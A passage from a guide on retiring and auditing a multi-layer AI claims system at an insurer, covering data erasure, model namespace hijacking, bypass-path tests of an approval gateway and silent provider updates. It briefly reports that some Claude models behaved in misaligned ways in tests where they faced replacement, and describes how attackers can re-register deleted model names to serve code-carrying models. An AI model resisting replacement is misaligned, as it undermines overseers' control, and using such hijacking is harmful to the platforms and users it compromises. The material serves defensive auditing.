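| Fine-tuned copies | Other teams' projects and training folders | Find each copy's owner and decide on it separately |
| Caches | The server, the proxy, the orchestrator | Empty them after the shutdown |
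| Search indexes | Tools that search claim notes or similar cases | Delete the entries, or rebuild the index without them |
| Backups | The backup system and saved disk images | Let them expire, and list what a restore must delete again |
| Logs | The log store and support tickets | Keep what investigators may need, remove secrets and set a deletion date |

A fine-tuned copy is a model that somebody has trained further for a new purpose. On the insurer's own machines it is a separate file, so deleting the original doesn't affect it. It may also contain patterns from the same customers' claims.

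Search indexes are easy to forget because they store data in another form. Many AI search tools divide documents into passages and, for each passage, store a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Deleting the original document doesn't necessarily delete the passages or the numbers.

Editing a backup is difficult and can damage it, so it is usually better to let backups expire on schedule. Until they do, restoring one could bring back the fraud server, its account and its old password together. The recovery instructions should therefore list what to remove before reconnecting anything.

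Logs and tickets can contain working secrets. After its break-in, Cloudflare searched its bug database and source code for them. Prince and colleagues explain that staff also deleted every recording of browser traffic from the wiki in case any contained tokens.

### Names that strangers can register again

A component's name can also remain in use after the component is gone. Knight reused its own flag, but strangers can take over some names. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author and title, and when an author deletes an account, the account name becomes available to anyone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker could register that name, upload a harmful model under the old title and wait for programs that still request the original.

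If an author deletes a model, programs that request it fail, which gives their owners some warning. Owners get less warning if the author first transferred the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model of the same name takes priority over the redirect, and programs switch to it without interruption.

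Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI still offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a connection to their own computer. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gave them the endpoint's permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim.

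These demonstrations don't establish how often criminals use the method. Google now scans daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that anyone who loads a model by name alone was still at risk.

One recommended safeguard is pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model by its unique identifier. Copying a checked model into the company's own storage is safer still, because the program no longer depends on an outside name. Searching code for model names, including in comments and default settings, is also recommended.

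To avoid creating such an opening itself, the insurer should keep its author account after removing any model it has published. It should take similar care with web domains and some cloud storage names.

The fraud server's numeric address is also a name of this kind. The batch job used that address, and somebody may have a forgotten copy of its script. If the insurer gives the address to another program, the script could send that program claim numbers every night. Keeping the address reserved avoids this problem, and logging any attempt to connect to it may reveal the script. Account names should stay reserved too, because some systems record permissions by name, and a new account with the old name could inherit them.

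### Erasing data and archiving models

The insurer has to decide what to erase permanently. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Rev. 2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort.

In the July 2025 draft of the revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) distinguished three methods. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against simple recovery attempts. "Purge" and "Destroy" also protect against laboratory techniques, but Purge may leave the device usable, while Destroy makes it unusable. Overwriting is less reliable on flash drives because some old data may be in spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach.

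None of this helps much with rented cloud storage, where the insurer has no physical access to the disks. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft notes that cryptographic erase may be the only workable option there. The owner encrypts the data and then destroys the key, which makes the data unreadable. A surviving copy of the key, perhaps in a backup, can therefore undo the erasure. Google Cloud has relied entirely on this method for its storage media since November 2025, according to Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage*. The same guide warns that customers remain responsible for deleting their own data and verifying that it is gone.

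The final edition, published in September 2025, leaves most technical detail to other standards and focuses on how an organisation should run a sanitisation programme. It also covers how far to trust a vendor's claim that its erasure works. The draft strongly advises consulting privacy and records officers before erasing anything. At the insurer, these officers might point out that a customer could still dispute a claim decision that the old model helped to make.

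In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's reasons include the value of old models to users and researchers, and the misaligned behaviour of some Claude models in tests where they faced replacement. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

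Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with running the model. Anthropic calls preservation a small, low-cost first step, whereas the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception, in which Anthropic "retired" the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users. An inventory should list such a model as running, even if its provider calls it retired.

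Anthropic's safety and welfare reasons hardly apply to a small model that produces fraud scores, so the insurer has less reason to keep its model indefinitely. It also has a reason to delete the model, which learned from customers' claims, because someone who obtained the file might be able to extract information about them. A reasonable compromise is to archive one encrypted copy of the weights until customers can no longer dispute the decisions, and delete the rest.

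The insurer can archive the weights in a data-only format, together with the code that computes the features and a list of the software versions it needs. The archive should not be a complete image of the old server, because that would preserve the server's flaws and perhaps its passwords. If someone has to check an old decision, an engineer can rebuild the model on a machine with no network connection.

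### What the standards ask for

Three sets of official guidance cover the end of an AI system's life, each with a different emphasis. Australia's AI technical standard for government covers it in statements 40 to 42. The overview, *Decommission*, describes the work as planning, delivery and documentation, and applies it to the entire production system. It presents a structured approach as a way to reduce the risk of unauthorised access or a data breach, and refers agencies to guidance on consulting the people affected and keeping detailed records.

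ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI models and systems, requires anyone decommissioning a model or system to involve the people responsible for its data and to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework is more general. It recommends that organisations have processes for phasing out AI systems safely and without increasing risk, and that they assign responsibility for deactivating systems that don't perform as intended.

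The European standard is the most direct of the three about deletion, while the Australian overview puts more emphasis on planning and records. The insurer can satisfy both by deleting the component and keeping a record of the deletion. The record should list each item's name and location, how and when it was deleted, and who checked the deletion. NIST's sanitisation draft includes a sample certificate that the insurer could adapt.

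The Australian overview counts repurposing a component as a form of decommissioning. Knight made its mistake when it repurposed its flag. Before the insurer reuses the fraud server's machine for another task, it should remove the old account, rules and files, then set the machine up as if it were new.

### Tests that should fail

A deletion record proves only that someone reported the work as done. The insurer can check by trying to use the component in every way that used to work:

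| Test | Result if the server has gone | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Request a score from the old address, from several parts of the network | No connection | A copy is running, or something else has the address |
| Log in to the claims database with the old account | The database rejects the login | The account survives, or somebody has recreated it |
| Use an access token from before the revocation, after it should have expired | The service rejects it | The service doesn't check expiry properly |
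| Place a test hold on an invented payout with the old account | The queue refuses it | The account still has write access |
| Restart the machines that ran the server | The server doesn't start | An old instruction remains in the scheduler or on a disk |
| Search all storage for the model file's digital fingerprint | Only the archived copy appears | Somebody kept an exact copy |
| Follow the access graph backwards from the payments queue | The old server and account don't appear | A permission remains |

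A test can also fail for the wrong reason, such as a mistyped address, while the server is still running. The engineer should run every test before the shutdown, when it should succeed, and save the exact commands. The engineer should also read the wording of any error, because a "permission denied" message from the fraud server means that the server is still running.

The login tests need the old credentials, so the insurer should keep a sealed copy until the tests are complete. One person can hold that copy and delete it afterward. Changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint, so a search for exact matches would miss a fine-tuned copy of the model or one in another format. The engineer has to look for those by name, size and owner.

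Restoring from a backup is the hardest test to arrange. An engineer loads a recent backup onto isolated machines, follows the recovery instructions and runs the same tests again. If the old account can log in to the restored claims database, a restore during a real emergency could bring that account back into service.

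## Auditing an AI system built in many layers

Confirming that the old fraud server is gone accounts for only one component. The insurer's managers also believe that the gateway controls the whole claims assistant. Auditors can check this belief by starting from a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "the gateway approved every write to the payments queue", rather than one too vague to test, such as "our AI is well governed".

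The auditor first has to define the terms. A write is any change to the queue, including a hold on a payout. A write counts as approved by the gateway if the gateway had already allowed the request that led to it. The audit period is April to September 2026, before the insurer contained or retired anything, so the batch job and the old fraud server were both running.

The audit's scope matters too. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines scope as the extent and boundaries of an audit, generally including the activities and period covered. If the insurer limited the scope to "the 2026 agent platform", the batch job would fall outside it, and an auditor could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

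Checking each layer separately can't establish the claim, because the claim covers the whole route to the queue. Suppose the gateway's team confirms that the gateway checks and logs every request it receives. The orchestrator's team confirms that only the gateway can call the orchestrator. The database team confirms that the queue accepts writes only from accounts with permission, and that the fraud server's account has permission to place holds. Even if all three teams are right, the batch job can still call the fraud server and cause a hold without going through the gateway. No team checked what else could call the fraud server.

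### Deleting the gateway from the graph

The quickest test for a bypass path is to delete the gateway and its edges from the access graph, then repeat the search from each component that could start a request. If the search still reaches the queue, the route it finds is a bypass path. If it doesn't, every route to the queue in the graph goes through the gateway.

| Search starts at | Reaches the queue before the deletion | Reaches it afterwards |
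|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Yes | No |
| Batch job | Yes | Yes, through the fraud server and its service account |
| Orchestrator | Yes | Yes, through the fraud server and its service account |

After the deletion, the agent platform can reach only the handlers' mailboxes. The batch job reaches the same six nodes as before.

The orchestrator probably wrote nothing to the queue without approval, because it normally calls the fraud server only when the gateway has passed it a request. But an intruder who took over the orchestrator could use it to write to the queue without approval, and so could an engineer who gave it a scheduled task. Blocking the batch job at the firewall would leave this route open. To close both routes, the insurer could make the queue refuse any hold that lacks an approval signed by the gateway for that specific claim.

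This test covers what could happen, and only along routes that someone has drawn in the graph. The graph includes the batch job's call to the fraud server because an engineer noticed it in the network flows. The auditor also needs a test that can reveal routes nobody knows about.

### Matching writes to approvals

The auditor starts with the queue's log and looks for the approval behind each write. This requires an identifier that stays with a request through every layer. The gateway assigns it, the orchestrator passes it on, and the fraud server copies it into the hold.

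CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard for logging in AI systems, requires this kind of traceability between log entries where it is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. The feasibility condition could exempt many legacy components. If the 2021 server had nowhere to store an identifier, the auditor would have to match holds to approvals by claim number and time. If the batch job then caused a hold shortly after an approved request for the same claim, that hold would look approved.

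Suppose the server does store identifiers. The queue's log lists 10,240 writes, all of them holds, and 10,112 have a matching approval:

writes without an approval = 10,240 − 10,112 = 128, or 1.25%

An identifier found in the gateway's log should count as a match only if its approval came before the write, concerned the same claim, and was not used for any other write. Otherwise someone could copy one genuine identifier onto any number of unapproved writes.

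The auditor then has to explain the 128 holds. The fraud server's account made all of them, but it also made the other 10,112, so the account name doesn't help. All 128 were made shortly after two in the morning, when the network flows show that only the batch job was connected to the fraud server. Saved copies of the job's score file confirm that the job caused the holds, since each of the 128 claims has a high score in the file from the night it was held.

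These claims had scored low when they arrived. The job rescores every open claim each night, and sometimes a customer's later claims raise the score of an earlier one. The server then places a hold, as its designers intended in 2021. Whoever connected the job to the server that year may never have realised that the job would hold payouts.

The claim is still false if the cause is innocent, because the gateway did not approve 128 writes. The audit report should include that finding even if every hold was justified. The insurer also learns that the batch job has a useful function that nobody had listed. Before retiring the job, the insurer should ask its investigators whether any of these holds stopped a fraud. If any did, it needs to rescore open claims through the gateway.

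Comparing only the totals could have hidden all this. Suppose the gateway's log also contains 10,240 requests that ended in a hold, but a fault stopped 128 of those holds from reaching the queue. The totals match, even though 128 holds are missing from the queue and 128 others in it have no approval. The auditor therefore has to check each log against the other. The missing holds may cost the insurer more, because it has probably paid those suspicious claims.

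Missing logs can defeat the test. If the queue didn't record a write, the write never gets onto the list, and the auditor doesn't know to investigate it. Microsoft kept no log of the Actor tokens it issued for Azure AD Graph, so nobody could have matched their use against a list of legitimate ones. Gaps in the gateway's log make approved writes look unapproved, which wastes time but doesn't hide a bypass.

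The auditor should check the queue's log before relying on it. If the queue numbers its writes, a gap in the numbers suggests a lost or deleted entry. The auditor can also compare the log with the finance department's own list of held payouts, provided that finance doesn't copy the list from the same log. CEN-CENELEC's draft calls for developers to document how the system handles logging failures, such as running out of log memory, and to justify how accurate its timestamps are. If the queue's clock runs even a few seconds behind the gateway's, an approval can appear to come after its write. The final text may differ from this draft, which ISO later listed as in the last steps of production.

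### Sending marked requests

The auditor can also test the logs directly by sending a fake claim along each route and then looking for it in the logs. Each claim has its own reserved number, so that nobody mistakes it for a customer's, and includes enough signs of fraud to trigger a hold. The payouts must be fake too, and finance has to know about the test so that none of them reaches the bank.

| Route of the test claim | Gateway's log | Orchestrator's log | Claims database's log | Queue's log |
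|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the agent platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Straight to the orchestrator | No | A refused call | No | No |
| Straight to the fraud server, as the batch job does | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Straight to the queue, with the fraud server's account | No | No | No | Yes |

The claim sent through the agent platform is the control. It appears in all four logs, so each log was working. When the claim sent straight to the fraud server is missing from the gateway's log, the auditor can conclude that it never passed through the gateway. Without the control, the auditor couldn't rule out that the gateway had failed to record it.

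The orchestrator's rejection of the call is a good result because it confirms that outsiders can't call it directly. The last row shows that someone who stole the fraud server's password could bypass that server, and only the queue would record what they did.

This test is the most convincing one to show a manager, who can see a hold appear in the queue with no trace in the gateway. But it covers only routes the auditor thought of, and it can't show whether a log that works during the test was also working in July.

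### What a random sample can show

Auditors usually check a sample because time is limited. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the queue's writes at random and finds an approval for every one. If p is the true share of unapproved writes, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

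When a sample contains no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. If more than about 1% of the writes had lacked approval, a sample of 300 would have contained at least one of them at least 95% of the time. This is useful for ruling out a common fault, but 1% of 10,240 writes is about 102, so a clean sample is compatible with roughly a hundred unapproved writes.

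The sample is much worse at finding a path that somebody uses rarely and on purpose:

| Unapproved writes among the 10,240 | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 128 | 2% |

The sample would almost certainly have revealed the batch job, which runs openly every night. An intruder who altered three payouts would probably have gone undetected. To lower the bound to one write in 10,000, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000, which is more than the queue contains. Sampling the identifiers is unnecessary because a computer can match all 10,240 in seconds. Sampling is more useful for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the gateway should have approved a request.

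The source of the sample matters as much as its size. If the auditor picks 300 entries from the gateway's log, every one will have an approval, because the unapproved writes aren't in that log. A sample taken only from office hours would also miss the batch job. No sample of past writes can reveal a route that an attacker has found but not yet used.

### Layers that outside providers run

The insurer can't draw an access graph of a model provider's systems or match records in the provider's logs. If the agent platform plans its steps with a rented language model, the auditor would want to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one whose safety tests the provider published.

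*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) investigates whether outsiders can establish this. A silent update is an undisclosed change that affects how a deployed system behaves. The provider may change a safety filter, the standing instructions or the rules for routing requests without changing the model itself.

Researchers asked 29 questions about each of nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and answered them using public documents and ordinary access to the models. They asked four more questions about seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock. The companies scored an average of 44% of the 37 available points, ranging from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

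| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name currently means | 2 |
| Published safety test figures | 7 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the model in service is the one tested | 0 |
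| Terms that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |

General model names make auditing harder. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An auditor who recorded only that name couldn't establish which model they had examined. Release notes are an incomplete guide. Eight companies publish them, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in an existing model's behaviour.

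Six of the questions are about retirement, such as whether there is a written policy, how much notice customers get and whether old and new versions overlap. A provider's policy may not cover every place where its model runs. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed the model until 10 September. One Cohere model stayed on Bedrock for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. So the insurer should record the host as well as the model, and follow the host's retirement dates.

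Six of the nine companies repeat substantial safety tests for major releases, six publish safety comparisons between versions, and five do both, so the results don't suggest that companies neglect safety testing. But outsiders lack a way to connect those results to the model they are using. The zero in the table depends partly on a strict standard. Anthropic comes closest to meeting it, since it names a fixed version in its safety report and customers can request that version. Abraham and Bucknall still don't count this as confirmation, because customers have only Anthropic's word that the model, its instructions and its filters match the ones it tested. Some of Anthropic's published figures also come from internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

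They cite Replicate, a hosting service that identifies each deployment by a digital fingerprint, as evidence that a firmer link is possible. Such fingerprints would make version records much more precise, but a customer would still have to trust the host to run the version it names.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence but didn't rescore them. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence of a secret change. They cover a particular period, and a company may have improved its documents since.

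The insurer can still request a fixed version, save the version name returned with each answer, and send the same invented claims every night to see whether the answers change. It should read the provider's terms first, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have clauses that could be read as restricting it. The audit report should list the version name under what the provider states, separate from what the auditor verified.

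### Who should audit and what to keep

ISO distinguishes internal audits, audits of a supplier by a customer or other interested party, and audits by outside certifiers or regulators. The insurer's internal audit department is best placed to run the three bypass tests, since the tests require access to the queue's log, the gateway's log and the graph. An outside auditor could repeat them later. The insurer probably isn't a large enough customer to audit its model provider, so it has to rely on published reports and its contract.

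The audit leader should be someone who did not build or run the gateway or approve the fraud server's exception. In the 2018 edition of its guidance, ISO asked for auditors who are independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, but acknowledged that small organisations might not fully achieve this. The 2026 edition keeps independence as one of its seven principles. A company with no audit department could ask an engineer from an unrelated team to lead.

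The auditor will still need the gateway team's help to understand the logs. ISO's guidance allows technical experts to advise an audit team without acting as auditors, so an engineer can explain what an empty identifier field means while the auditor decides whether the 128 writes break the rule. The auditor should copy the logs directly from where the insurer stores them, because a summary from the gateway team may leave out whatever the gateway didn't record.

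ISO's guidance aims for audits in which people working independently would reach similar conclusions. A second auditor should be able to repeat the matching and arrive at 128. For that, the insurer should keep:

- the exact claim, the definitions, the scope and the period;
- the access graph as it stood, with the source of each edge;
- untouched copies of the logs, with a digital fingerprint of each file so that later changes show up;
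- the program that matched the records, and the list of writes it couldn't match;
- the explanation of each unmatched write and the evidence for it;
- the marked test claims, their routes and the times the auditor sent them;
- the version names that outside providers returned;
- anything the auditor couldn't test, such as a week without logs.

The people who run the gateway and the queue shouldn't be able to alter these copies. The copies contain details of customers' claims, so their contents also need to be limited. Claim numbers, times and identifiers are enough for the matching, so the auditor can leave out medical reports and bank details.

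### When to audit again

An AI system soon changes after an audit, so Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of change that should oblige a model provider to act. A large change in a model's abilities, or in what it refuses to do, would require new safety tests. A gradual shift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documents. A change to a surrounding part, such as a filter, a routing rule or the tools a model can use, would require an entry in a public log. They offer their numerical thresholds only as examples and acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to the fixed prompts while the model's other answers drift.

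The insurer can use the same idea for its own system:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new account, or a new permission on the payments queue | The graph search |
| A new route into the fraud server, or a firewall change | The graph search and the marked requests |
| A new version of the gateway, or new approval rules | All three tests |
| An interruption in any of the logs | The marked requests, and a search for other records of the missing period |
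| A different version name, or changed answers, from a rented model | The insurer's tests of the agent |
| The retirement of a component | All three tests, to confirm that its routes have gone |
| A break-in or an acquisition | The whole audit, starting with the inventory |

Once somebody has written the programs, the graph search and the matching take little enough computing power to run every night. The insurer could then learn of an unapproved write the next morning instead of at the yearly audit. It still needs the yearly audit because the nightly programs can't detect a component that is missing from both the graph and the logs.

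### What a certificate covers

The insurer might hope an official certificate would save it this work. The best-known one for AI is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The 2023 text became a European standard in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists internal audit and management review among the standard's requirements, and its reference controls cover logs, human oversight and suppliers.

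These requirements apply to how an organisation manages its AI. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, by the certification firm SAI Assurance, explains that the standard covers risks across an organisation, not the details of specific applications. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* calls the standard light on detail. The insurer could have a good written policy on logging, follow it for the gateway, and still know nothing about the batch job.

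A certification audit also works differently from the tests above. LRQA, another certifier, reviews documents on a first visit, carries out the initial audit on a second, and returns for surveillance visits after issuing the certificate, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets rules for certifiers on conflicts of interest, the scope of certification and how to sample an organisation's sites. These rules should make certificates more consistent, but a certifier who follows them has no particular reason to match 10,240 writes to their approvals.

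A supplier's certificate has the same limits. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says that AWS's certification means an independent party has validated that the company is taking proactive steps to manage AI's risks and opportunities. That is useful when choosing a supplier, but it doesn't establish which model version answered a request last Tuesday, or whether anyone can reach the insurer's queue without going through the gateway. The insurer should read the scope of any certificate to see which services it covers.

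US guidance on the security of AI systems was unfinished in mid-2026. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, covers the security of AI components, the use of AI in cyber defence and protection against attacks that use AI. In May 2026, the roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) showed that a public draft and the final version were still to come. NIST intends the profile to help organisations measure their current practices and find gaps, so an auditor could use the preliminary draft as a list of topics to check.

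ISO/IEC 42001 can still help the insurer get the tests done, because it requires internal audits but leaves the organisation some choice over what they examine. The insurer can add the claim "the gateway approved every write to the payments queue" to its audit programme, and the certifier can then ask for the latest list of unmatched writes on each visit.
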